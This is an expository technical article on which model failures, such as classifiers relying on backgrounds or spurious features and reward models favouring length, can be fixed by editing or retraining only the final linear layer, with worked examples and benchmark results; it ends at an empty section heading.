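# Which alignment failures can be repaired by editing only the final linear layer

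## What the final linear layer does, and what changing it can do

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. The last layer is usually the simplest. It multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, may add a constant, and produces the output. This layer is called the *head*, and the list it receives is the *final hidden state*, written h. The earlier layers, when kept as training left them, are called the *frozen representation*.

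The head holds a small share of a large network's parameters, and its arithmetic is simple enough to do on paper, which makes it an attractive place to correct a system that misbehaves. A *head edit*, meaning any change to the head alone, takes little data and computing power compared with retraining the whole network. But the head's only input is h, so a head edit can change how much each part of h counts towards the output but cannot supply anything that the layers below did not compute.

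Here, an alignment failure occurs when a system acts on something its designers did not intend, though it may have the information it needs to act well. An image classifier may label an animal by the grass behind it. A model that grades answers may give higher marks to longer ones. A language model may answer a question wrongly while its internal state distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one. The definition is broad enough to include both statistical shortcuts and deception because all these systems end in a linear layer.

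### One formula, three kinds of system

The arithmetic is

score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h means "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results", and b is a constant called the bias term. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, treat all functions of this form as one family and obtain different predictors by placing a different function on top. Taking the sign of the score gives a two-way classifier. Leaving the score alone gives a predictor of a quantity. They also point out that b is only a weight in disguise: append a constant 1 to h, and b becomes the weight on that extra entry.

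A classifier with many classes has one weight vector for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single vector is enough, because the sign of its score determines the class.

A reward model scores responses to guide the training of a language model. Its h summarises a prompt and a response together, and its head is a single vector that turns h into one number. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) writes this number as w·h, with no bias term. In a language model, the head is the output layer, often labelled "lm_head" in code. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) defines it as the final linear layer that maps the hidden state to a score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The model converts the logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and computes a new h for the next one.

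A reward head is a single vector that computes only the reward, while an output layer has many thousands of vectors, one for each token. Each vector is used in every context where its token might appear, so an edit that improves answers to one kind of question can worsen answers to all the others.

### Three ways to edit a head

The most thorough edit is *last-layer retraining*, which discards w and b, keeps the network below unchanged, and fits new values on held-out examples. A *core feature* is a property that should decide the output, and a *spurious feature* is one that merely occurred alongside a core feature in the training data. If the two are uncorrelated in the new examples, putting weight on the spurious feature no longer helps the new head fit them.

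Another approach keeps the old weights but removes one direction from them. Suppose a vector p of length 1 marks the direction in which h moves when an unwanted property is present. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) estimate such directions in reward models by taking the average h over examples that have the property, subtracting the average over examples that lack it, and scaling the result to length 1. They then remove the p component from h before the head scores it, which is called *null-space projection*.

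The simplest edit changes the bias term. For a given output, this adds the same constant to the score of every input, so it can move a classifier's threshold or make one word less likely in every context, but it cannot change which of two inputs scores higher on that output. In a reward model that only has to rank two responses, the constant cancels out.

Fein and colleagues change h, and Liu and colleagues change w. These turn out to be the same edit. Let a be the strength of the removal, with a = 1 for complete removal. The component of h along p is p·h, so the cleaned state is h − a(p·h)p, and its score is

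w·(h − a(p·h)p) = w·h − a(p·h)(w·p) = (w − a(w·p)p)·h

The right-hand side is the score that the untouched h would get from a new head, w' = w − a(w·p)p. Removing a direction from the state and removing it from the weights give identical outputs on every input. (A strength above 1 goes past removal and gives the direction the opposite weight.)

The identity extends to any change that multiplies h by a fixed matrix A and adds a fixed vector c. The score w·(Ah + c) + b equals (Aᵀw)·h + (w·c + b), where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. This is the score from a head with different weights and a different constant, so every fixed linear clean-up of the final hidden state is a head edit. The same clean-up applied at an earlier layer is not a head edit, because nonlinear layers come after it.

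### A worked example

Suppose h has two entries, (core, spurious), each either 1 or −1, and the right answer is the sign of the core feature. Training has produced the head w = (1, 3) with no bias term, which gives the spurious feature three times as much weight as the core feature. An input with h = (1, −1) scores 1 − 3 = −2, but the right answer is positive.

A bias shift of +3 would correct that input by raising its score to 1. But it would also raise the score of (−1, 1), which should be negative, from 2 to 5. No constant shift can give both inputs the correct sign, because the one that should be negative always scores higher than the one that should be positive.

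Removing the spurious direction works. With p = (0, 1) and a = 1, w·p is 3, so the new head is (1, 3) − 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 0). The input (1, −1) now scores +1.

That relied on knowing the direction exactly, but in practice researchers have to estimate it. Suppose the estimate is (0.6, 0.8). Then w·p = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, and the new head is (1 − 1.8, 3 − 2.4) = (−0.8, 0.6). The input (1, 1), which was correctly classified with a score of 4, now scores −0.2 and is misclassified.

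| Input (core, spurious) | Right sign | Original head (1, 3) | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | 4 | 1 | −0.2 |
| (1, −1) | + | −2 | 1 | −1.4 |
| (−1, 1) | − | 2 | −1 | 1.4 |
| (−1, −1) | − | −4 | −1 | 0.2 |

The botched repair gets none of the four inputs right, whereas the original head got two. The direction it removed carried some of the wanted signal as well as the unwanted signal. Two signals that share directions in this way are *entangled*.

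An ordinary dataset would produce the slanted estimate. Suppose the two features agree in seven examples out of eight. Among examples with spurious = 1, the core feature then averages 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75, and among the others it averages −0.75. The difference between the two averages is (1.5, 2), which scales to (0.6, 0.8) at length 1. If the features agreed half the time, the same calculation would give (0, 1). Fein and colleagues approximate this balanced case with matched pairs. To find a direction for length, they compare a wordy correct answer with a concise correct answer to the same question, so that correctness does not vary.

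Fitting the classifier more carefully may not remove the slant. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied classifiers trained to find an unwanted property so that it can be projected out. They assumed that wanted and unwanted features occupy separate entries of h and that the unwanted ones alone suffice for perfect detection. Even under these favourable conditions, they proved, a classifier that maximises its margin (its distance from the nearest examples) will put some weight on the wanted features whenever those features help to separate the hardest cases. Projecting out the classifier's direction then mixes the wanted and unwanted features. In their two-dimensional illustration, the wanted feature is profession and the unwanted one is gender, and a fair classifier becomes unfair after one projection.

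The same thing happens with the numbers above. Removing (0.6, 0.8) from the clean head (1, 0), which ignores the spurious feature, gives (0.64, −0.48), which depends on it. In experiments on language inference, sentiment and other tasks, Kumar and colleagues found that the damage from repeated projection grew with the correlation between the two properties, until the classifier was guessing at random.

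Better data fixes a bad estimate of the spurious direction. It helps less when the spurious and core signals overlap in h itself, because even a perfectly estimated spurious direction then contains part of the core signal. Last-layer retraining is more flexible here, because it can choose any weights that cancel the spurious signal and keep some of the core one. This is impossible for every head only if both signals lie along the same line.

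### Two limits on every head

The output depends on the input only through h, so if two inputs produce the same h, no edit to the head can give them different outputs. This is a special case of the data processing inequality, by which a later stage of processing never contains more information about the input than the stage before it. Alain and Bengio (2016) apply the inequality to neural networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Two inputs rarely produce exactly the same h in practice, but nearly identical states cause similar trouble. The difference between their scores is w·(h₁ − h₂), so telling them apart takes very large weights, which also magnify noise.

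A linear head may be unable to score states correctly even when they are distinct. Suppose h records whether a user's claim is true and whether a response agrees with it, each as 1 or −1, and the response deserves a high score when the two match. A head would need to give positive scores at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative scores at the two mismatched inputs. Adding the two positive scores cancels the weights and leaves 2b, so the bias b must be positive. Adding the two negative scores also leaves 2b, so b must be negative. No head can meet both conditions, although h contains all the information needed. A head can succeed only if an earlier layer has already computed whether the two match and stored the result along a separate direction.

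The other limit is that a head can fit too much. If h has d entries, a head with a bias term can reproduce any two-way labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position (roughly, no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). Kakade's lecture notes *Growth Functions and the VC dimension* give a short construction. It uses the origin, labelled y₀, and the d points that have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, labelled y₁, …, y_d, where each label is arbitrarily 1 or −1. If the bias b is y₀ and the i-th weight is yᵢ − y₀, the score at every point equals its label.

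For any d + 2 points, there is some labelling that a linear layer cannot produce. The points can always be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and if the groups had different labels, a point in the overlap would need both. The matching problem above is the case d = 2, where each group is a pair of opposite corners of a square and the diagonals joining them cross.

Language models of seven or eight billion parameters often have an h of 4,096 entries. A head on such a model can perfectly fit 4,097 random yes-or-no labels, and it still has a one-half chance of doing so with twice as many. Correcting all of a few hundred examples of bad behaviour with a new head therefore doesn't show that the repair will work on other examples. That evidence has to come from examples not used in the fitting, preferably of kinds that the fitting set did not contain. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David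 show that the number of examples needed for reliable learning grows roughly in proportion to d. Removing a single direction is less likely to memorise labels because it involves far fewer free choices, but it can fail badly in other ways, as the example above shows.

### Readable from h, used by the head

To find out what h contains, researchers fit a second linear classifier to it without changing the network. Alain and Bengio named these classifiers *linear probes* and compared them to thermometers placed at different points in the network. A probe has the familiar form of weights times hidden state, plus a constant, followed by a function that turns scores into probabilities. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probes' error on held-out images fell at almost every step, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block of layers. The layers rearranged the information already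 in the input into a form that a linear classifier could use, without adding any. Alain and Bengio attribute this to training, which directly pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable.

A linear probe fitted to h has the same form as a head, so if it predicts the right output on fresh data, its weights are a candidate replacement for the head. If a probe fails despite ample training data, retraining the last layer will fail too, because both methods search the same set of linear functions.

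But a property can be readable from h without affecting the output. Moving h along p changes the output in proportion to w·p, so if w·p is zero, the output stays the same even when a probe can detect the property perfectly. In one experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a grammatical property about equally well whether or not the model's task required it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in vision models trained to count objects, a probe could accurately recover the count from certain final-layer states, yet swapping those states for others no longer changed the prediction. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), adds that a probe may succeed by detecting something merely correlated with its target, as word frequency is with part of speech.

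The reverse case is more hopeful for alignment. Here, a desirable property can be read from the model's activations, but the model doesn't use it in its output. Ding and Zhang asked language models questions in which the stated evidence contradicted common sense, such as a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models, the yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 53% of the time. A linear probe, fitted only on questions where evidence and common sense agreed, recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time. However, the probe used whichever layer worked best, so the result alone does not show that a new output layer would be enough.

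In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) used prompts that assigned values to named keys, inserted filler, and then asked for one of the values. On trials where the model Qwen2.5-3B gave a wrong value, a linear probe on its final-layer state, which feeds the output head, found the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. They define the information *available* as what the hidden state reveals about the right value, and the information *used* as what the model's answer reveals about it. If a probe's predictions carry more information about the right value than the model's answers do, the model is using less than is available. The remedy they tried was to restate the assignment close to the question, which raised the score from 0 to 399 out of 400 with 1,024 tokens of filler. This doesn't show whether new output weights could do as well without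 disrupting the model's predictions of the same words in other contexts.

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, researchers delete that information and measure how the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits this method with making explicit the distinction between decoding information and showing that the model uses it. Kumar and colleagues' result suggests that a drop in performance may come from damage to features the researchers meant to keep, so Ding and Zhang ran controls. Deleting their direction from a late layer of a seven-billion-parameter model removed 96% of the difference between its predictions for paired questions, while deleting a random direction removed essentially none. The model depended on the direction to compare the questions, but pushing the state along it did not reliably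 flip any answers.

### Linear concept erasure

The slanted direction in the worked example raises the question of what a correct removal would look like when wanted and unwanted properties are correlated. *LEACE* (2023), whose title abbreviates "least-squares concept erasure", answers it for linear methods. The paper proves that two conditions are equivalent: no linear classifier can predict a property from h better than a constant guess, and the average h is the same for every value of the property. It then derives the smallest change to h that makes the averages equal:

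h' = h − W⁺PW(h − m)

Here m is the average of h, and W is a matrix that rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions. P projects onto the directions that correlate with the property after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the operation reduces to plain projection when the data has zero mean and already varies equally in all directions. The whole operation multiplies h by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, so applying it to the final hidden state is a head edit.

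In the two-number example with seven-in-eight agreement, LEACE replaces h with the single quantity core − 0.75 × spurious, and the head (1, 3) becomes (1, −0.75). The four inputs in the table now score 0.25, 1.75, −1.75 and −0.25. All four signs are right, whereas projecting out the difference of means got all four wrong. The drawback is that the score of the common input (1, 1) falls from 4 to 0.25, which is only slightly above zero.

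The guarantee covers only linear readers. A small nonlinear network may still recover the erased property, and *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can prevent this in general without badly damaging the rest of h. Because a head is linear, this limit matters less for it than two others. First, the averages are equal on the data used to fit the eraser, but only approximately equal on new data. Second, they are equal over the whole population, but may still differ within each class of the task.

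An experiment in *LEACE* suggests how much the last point can matter. It erased gender from the last hidden layer of BERT, an older language model, which was used to predict people's professions from short biographies. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the profession classifier on the erased states raised accuracy to 78.1% but reversed most of the drop in the gap, bringing it back up to 0.158, even though a logistic regression could no longer predict gender from those states.

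He, Li and colleagues (2026) give a likely explanation in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They prove that when the task and the unwanted property are associated, any erasure that hides the property from linear readers both across the whole population and within each task class also destroys the linear signal for the task. In the two-number example, the spurious feature still leaks after LEACE among inputs whose core feature is 1. Their value is 0.25 if the spurious feature is 1 and 1.75 if it is −1, so a simple threshold tells them apart. He, Li and colleagues found this kind of leakage in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces, across 85 pairs of attributes.

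Researchers have proposed two ways to reduce the trade-off. The method in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) erases the property across the population while keeping the covariance between h and the task label fixed, and it tends to help most when task and property are highly correlated. He and colleagues equalise the averages within each task class. On chest X-rays, where they wanted to keep the diagnosis of a collapsed lung and hide the presence of a chest tube, this recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE. In the two-number example, their method leaves only the core feature in h. The spurious feature can still be guessed correctly from the core one seven times in eight, because the two are correlated in the data.

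## Image classifiers that rely on backgrounds: retraining the last layer

Image classifiers often rely on whatever tends to appear beside an object. In ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, most pictures of butterflies also contain flowers, and most pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) give these examples in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, along with a more worrying one, in which networks for detecting pneumonia relied on metal tokens that appear in chest X-rays from particular hospitals. Many earlier researchers attributed such failures to poor representations and concluded that the whole network needed more careful training. Kirichenko and colleagues argued that the representation is often good enough and that the problem is in the final layer.

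### Waterbirds

Kirichenko and colleagues' main test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that other researchers made in 2019 by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has 4,795 images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the group of 3,498 as waterbirds on water. This appears to be a slip, because Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, count 3,693 landbirds and only 1,102 waterbirds.

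A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these images right and the other 240 wrong. Average accuracy can therefore be high even when the classifier ignores the birds, so researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

To find out what the networks had learned, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on several versions of the data and tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds against plain grey. With the usual 95% correlation between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary images and 93.7% on grey ones. When they removed the 240 exceptions, so that the background predicted the label perfectly, worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4% on ordinary images but was still 94% on grey ones. A network trained only on grey images reached 95.5%.

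Both tests used the same head, so information about the bird must already have been reaching the output. That information was enough to determine the answer once the background no longer favored a different class. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits for a full image are close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the logits for the background alone. The head (1, 3) in the previous section's worked example combined its two features in the same way.

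The effect is not limited to backgrounds. Reversing the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the distraction, produced almost the same pattern. With a perfect correlation between bird and background, the network scored 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

If the fault is in the weights, new weights should fix it. Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of last-layer retraining *Deep Feature Reweighting*. It works as follows:

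1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the training data. This step needs no information about groups.
2. Discard the head and freeze everything below it. Run held-out images through the frozen representation, save h for each one, and rescale every entry of h to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Make the held-out data group-balanced by keeping every image from the smallest group and drawing an equally large random sample from each of the others.
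4. Fit a new head to the balanced data by logistic regression. Repeat this with ten random balanced samples and average the resulting weights.

With labels y of 1 or −1, the regression in the last step looks for the w and b that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))) + λ Σ |wⱼ|

The first sum runs over the images and is large when the score has the wrong sign. The second runs over the entries of w and penalises large weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength and is the only setting that needs tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues choose λ by fitting on half of the held-out data and checking worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refit on all the held-out data.

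The penalty matters because the balanced sample is small. On Waterbirds it has about 500 images, while h has 2,048 entries, which is more than enough for a head to memorise the labels. Adding the penalty raised worst-group accuracy on new images from 87.7% to 92.9%.

### Benchmark results

The table gives percent accuracy on four benchmarks before and after replacing the head. In CelebA, the task is to classify whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender, because only 1% of the training images show blond men. The other two benchmarks use text and a BERT language model. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither, and words such as "no" and "never" are correlated with contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature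 is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The last column gives results for Group DRO, a strong competing method that trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups it handles worst and needs a group label for every training example.

| Dataset | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head | Average, original head | Average, new head | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
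| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 69.9 |

Retraining only the last layer roughly matched a method that retrains the entire network. Average accuracy fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious feature usually predicts the label. The gains on text were smaller, and on CivilComments the classifier still mislabeled three in ten comments in the worst group.

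Retraining more of the network on the same balanced data did not help. In a separate run on Waterbirds, replacing the last layer gave 93.1%, replacing the last block of layers gave 90.7%, and training every layer from scratch gave 35.6%. The held-out set is too small to train a bird classifier from scratch.

The repair worked even on networks first trained without the rare groups. Kirichenko and colleagues added those groups only when refitting the last layer, and worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds, from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA and from 8.4% to 66.5% on CivilComments.

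Retraining the last layer works well on Waterbirds partly because the network started from weights learned on ImageNet. When the network started from random weights instead, a new head raised worst-group accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9%. A new head on ImageNet features that had not been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7%. The pattern reverses on CelebA, a much larger dataset, where a new head reached 85.0% on a network that had started from random weights but only 73.1% on ImageNet features with no further training.

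Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a more limited edit to the head, a method from work on rare classes that multiplies each class's weight vector by a single number. Its worst-group accuracy was 40.0% on Waterbirds and 35.6% on CelebA, lower than with the original heads. Rescaling a vector doesn't change its direction, so the relative weights on bird and background features stay the same.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

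Waterbirds is an artificial dataset designed to have one strong spurious feature, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tried their method on networks trained on ImageNet, using photographs from nine broad classes. As a baseline, they fitted a head to 45,000 original photographs. It classified 92% of objects correctly against a black background but only 86% against a background taken from another, randomly chosen image. They then fitted another head to images with shuffled backgrounds.

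The new head modestly reduced the classifier's reliance on backgrounds. The share of images whose prediction stayed the same when the background changed rose from 87.5% with the baseline head to 92.4% with the new one. Among images with mismatched backgrounds, the share assigned to the background's class fell from 14.8% to 11.2%. A vision transformer, which has a different design, gave similar results.

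Texture was harder to correct. When an object's texture suggests one class and its shape another, ImageNet networks tend to classify it by texture, while people usually go by shape. The *shape bias* is the share of such images that a classifier classifies by shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4%. Refitting the head on a version of ImageNet with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, but reduced accuracy on normal photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. Refitting on a mixture of normal and scrambled images raised the shape bias to 30.6% and reduced accuracy only to 74.5%.

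Training the whole network on the mixture gave a shape bias of 34.7%, not much more than retraining the head alone. Training the whole network only on scrambled images gave 81.4%, far more than any head trained on the original features. The ordinary network represents shape well enough for a new head to use it somewhat more, but apparently not well enough for the head to rely on shape.

### Group balance and other explanations

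In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why retraining the last layer had improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data was a random part of the original training set, with the same shortage of rare groups. LaBonte had called this a "free lunch" in earlier work.

Their initial hypothesis had two parts. The first was *neural collapse*, in which long training draws the h vectors of each class together until they nearly coincide with the class average. If most waterbirds are on water, that average mainly reflects waterbirds on water, and a head fitted to it will be biased. Held-out images do not collapse, so a head fitted to them has more varied points to separate. The second part concerned how the head is fitted. Gradient descent on logistic regression gradually approaches the classifier with the largest margin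 (distance from the nearest examples), and theory links a large margin to good worst-group accuracy in some settings.

The evidence supported neither part. On the four benchmarks above, neural collapse did not appear within the usual length of training. The new heads approached the largest-margin solution extremely slowly, and margin size predicted group accuracy poorly.

The mix of groups in the held-out data did matter. Retraining the head brought large gains over ordinary training when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data, no improvement when the mix was the same, and losses when the balance was worse. Hill and colleagues also compared retrained heads with ordinary networks while controlling for the amount of data and its balance. The worst-group accuracies of the two had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

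This finding is compatible with Kirichenko and colleagues' advice to use held-out data, although the two seem to conflict. They found that a head fitted to a balanced part of the original training set reached 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for held-out data. They attribute the difference to the network having already fitted the rare training images, so that its h vectors for those images differ from its h vectors for new images of the same kind. On CelebA, refitting the head on training data balanced only by class gave 52.9%. Balancing the groups accounts for most of the gap between that and 88.3%, although the two procedures also differed in other details. Using held-out data accounts for the last 7.6 points.

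The method of balancing the groups also matters. Keeping all the images and drawing from the rare groups more often gave only 67.7% on CelebA's held-out data, compared with 88.3% for discarding surplus images.

### Retraining without group labels

Deep Feature Reweighting requires group labels for the held-out images, and often nobody has recorded them. Two variants are designed to work without these labels.

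*Class-balanced retraining* equalises classes rather than groups, so it needs only the ordinary class labels. It helps when the rarest group belongs to a rare class. In CelebA, about 15% of the people are blond and 1% are blond men. Giving blond and non-blond people equal weight raises the share of blond men from 1% to about 3.3%, whereas full group balance would raise it to 25%. In MultiNLI the three classes are already equal in size, so there is nothing to correct.

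*Automatic feature reweighting* goes further by using the original classifier's mistakes. The weight of each held-out example in the new fit is proportional to

(1/n) × exp(−γp)

where n is the number of held-out examples in its class, p is the probability that the original classifier gave to the correct class, and γ is a number to be tuned. With γ = 0 this is class-balanced retraining. With a larger γ, examples that the original classifier got wrong count for more.

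Suppose that 95% of waterbirds are on water and the classifier gives them p = 0.9, while the 5% on land get p = 0.1. With γ = 3.68, each waterbird on land has exp(3.68 × 0.8) ≈ 19 times the weight of a waterbird on water, so the two groups have equal influence on the new head. This requires no background labels, because the original classifier's errors show which waterbirds are on land.

Hill and colleagues conclude that both variants succeed mainly because of this hidden balancing of groups. This suggests that they will fail when the original classifier makes its mistakes for some other reason, because the extra weight then goes to the wrong examples. Mislabelled images could cause this, and Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains some. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that, in practice,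 automatic feature reweighting still requires group labels for part of the held-out data.

### When the core feature is too hard to learn

Balanced data cannot help if h lacks the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested for this limit with *Dominoes*, images that stack two smaller pictures vertically. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to recognise. The bottom half, which determines the label, is harder to recognise and shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The researchers trained small networks from random weights, with the top half matching the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

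At 100%, every network relied entirely on the top half and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted a linear probe to h on balanced data to see whether it could recover the bottom half. At 95% and 99%, the probe did almost as well as a network trained without any distraction. At 100%, it still did well on digits and clothing but failed on cars and trucks.

As a control for these results, another network was trained on the top halves alone, so it could not have learned anything about the bottom halves. A probe fitted to its h in the same way reached 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks, compared with 50% for guessing.

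The network trained on complete images with a perfect correlation did about as badly as the control on cars and trucks, so it had apparently learned almost nothing about vehicles. It was also no better than the control on clothing. A high probe score there doesn't show that the network had learned to recognise coats, because features for telling 0 from 1 also happen to separate coats from dresses. Training on the full images clearly helped only on 7s and 9s, where the network scored about 99% and the control about 92%.

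This is probably because training gains little from a harder feature when a spurious one predicts the label perfectly. A few exceptions make the harder feature useful. When the correlation was 99%, the one image in a hundred that broke it was enough for the network to learn about vehicles. In other cases, retraining the last layer repairs only part of the failure. In a test with coloured digits, where each class had its own colour, perfect correlation again produced a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Retraining the last layer raised it to 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the correlation.

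### Skin lesions

Le and colleagues applied Deep Feature Reweighting to classifying skin lesions in photographs as malignant or benign. In their training data, 46% of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones do. To get a balanced held-out set, they had to create the missing group by adding patches to images of malignant lesions. The table shows accuracy in percent for each group.

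| Group | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Malignant lesions without a patch, previously the worst group, improved by more than 21 points. But benign lesions without a patch dropped by almost 17 points and became the worst group. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%.

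These figures suggest that the patch was not the main cause of the original errors. Adding a patch to malignant lesions changed the original classifier's accuracy only from 64.4% to 65.0%. A simpler explanation is that the training data had more than seven benign images for each malignant one, which made the classifier less likely to label a lesion malignant. The held-out set had equal numbers of each, so the new head labeled more lesions malignant and made more mistakes on benign ones. Among images without a patch, the average accuracy over the two classes rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Shifting the bias term alone, which moves the decision threshold, could have produced most of the change on these images.

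Among images with a patch, the same average rose from 82.5% to 97.2%. The new classifier does much better on these images than on those without a patch, which is odd because patches carry no useful information about lesions. It may have learned to distinguish the added patches, which appear only on malignant lesions, from the real ones, which appear only on benign lesions. If so, the balanced data contained a new spurious feature.

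Le and colleagues also examined individual entries of h. The new head gave zero weight to 96% of them, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. Using maps of which image regions activate each entry, they found that some responded to patches, skin or image borders, and many of these had zero weight. Others responded only to the lesion. But the new head also kept entries that responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch instead in images with one.

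The head has only one weight for an entry that mixes the two signals. In principle, it could cancel the unwanted signal by giving a negative weight to another entry that responds only to patches, but the penalty on large weights discourages this because it favours giving such entries a weight of zero. Le and colleagues caution that activation maps can be inaccurate and that their findings may not carry over to other datasets.

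### Other kinds of shift need other layers

In Waterbirds, the test images contain the same kinds of birds and backgrounds as the training images, but in different combinations. Other distribution shifts change the images themselves. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked which part of a network is best to retrain for each kind of shift. They retrained one block of layers at a time in trained networks, using a small set of labelled images from the new setting, and left the other layers frozen.

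They sorted the changes into three types. In an input-level shift, the images are blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted. In a feature-level shift, the classes stay the same but contain different things, such as new kinds of vegetable in the class "vegetables". In an output-level shift, the relation between features and labels changes. Waterbirds and CelebA are of this type, as is CIFAR-Flip, an artificial task that reverses the numbering of ten classes. The table gives accuracy in percent on the new data.

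| Type of shift | Dataset | Best part to retrain | No retraining | Best part retrained | All layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | CIFAR-10-C | First block | 52.6 | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| Input | ImageNet-C | First block | 18.2 | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Feature | Living-17 | Middle block | 80.7 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Feature | Entity-30 | Middle block | 58.6 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Output | CIFAR-Flip | Last layer | 0 | 93.8 | 85.9 |
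| Output | Waterbirds | Last layer | 31.7 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| Output | CelebA | Last layer | 27.8 | 86.2 | 82.2 |

The starting figures for Waterbirds and CelebA are well below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so they are probably worst-group accuracies. Retraining the last layer worked best only for output-level shifts. CIFAR-Flip is the purest example, because reversing the order of the head's ten weight vectors repairs it exactly.

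Lee and colleagues prove that whether a repair is possible can depend on the choice of layer. They consider a two-layer network with output v·φ(Bx), where x is the input, B is the first layer's weight matrix, v is the head, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. If a corruption multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A, changing the first layer from B to BA⁻¹ undoes the damage, since BA⁻¹Ax = Bx.

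A new head may be unable to do the same. Suppose every entry of Bx is positive on the original data and the corruption reverses the sign of the input. Then every entry of Bx becomes negative, and φ sets them all to zero. All inputs now have the same h, so no head can give different outputs for different inputs.

When the labels change, sometimes only an edit to the last layer can repair the model. For example, if every correct output changes sign, replacing the last layer's weights v with −v repairs the model completely. If those weights are all positive, no change to the first layer can work, because φ never produces a negative number and so the output can't be negative either.

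Lee and colleagues got similar results when they added noise to the weights of one block of a trained network and then tried to restore its accuracy by retraining different parts. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, while retraining the head reached only 33.7%. When the noise was in the head, retraining the head restored accuracy to 91.8%.

Choosing the right layer to retrain doesn't always make a large difference. On tissue images from a new hospital, where differences in lighting make the shift mostly input-level, retraining the earliest layer of a vision transformer gave 95.6% accuracy and retraining the last layer gave 90.1%. With a different training algorithm, the earliest layer gave 96.9% and the last layer 96.7%, and the network scored 96.2% without any retraining. The choice mattered more on Living-17, a feature-level shift, where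 retraining the last layer of a vision transformer raised accuracy from 65.6% to only 72.6%, compared with 86.1% for the best middle block.

### Frozen features in 2026

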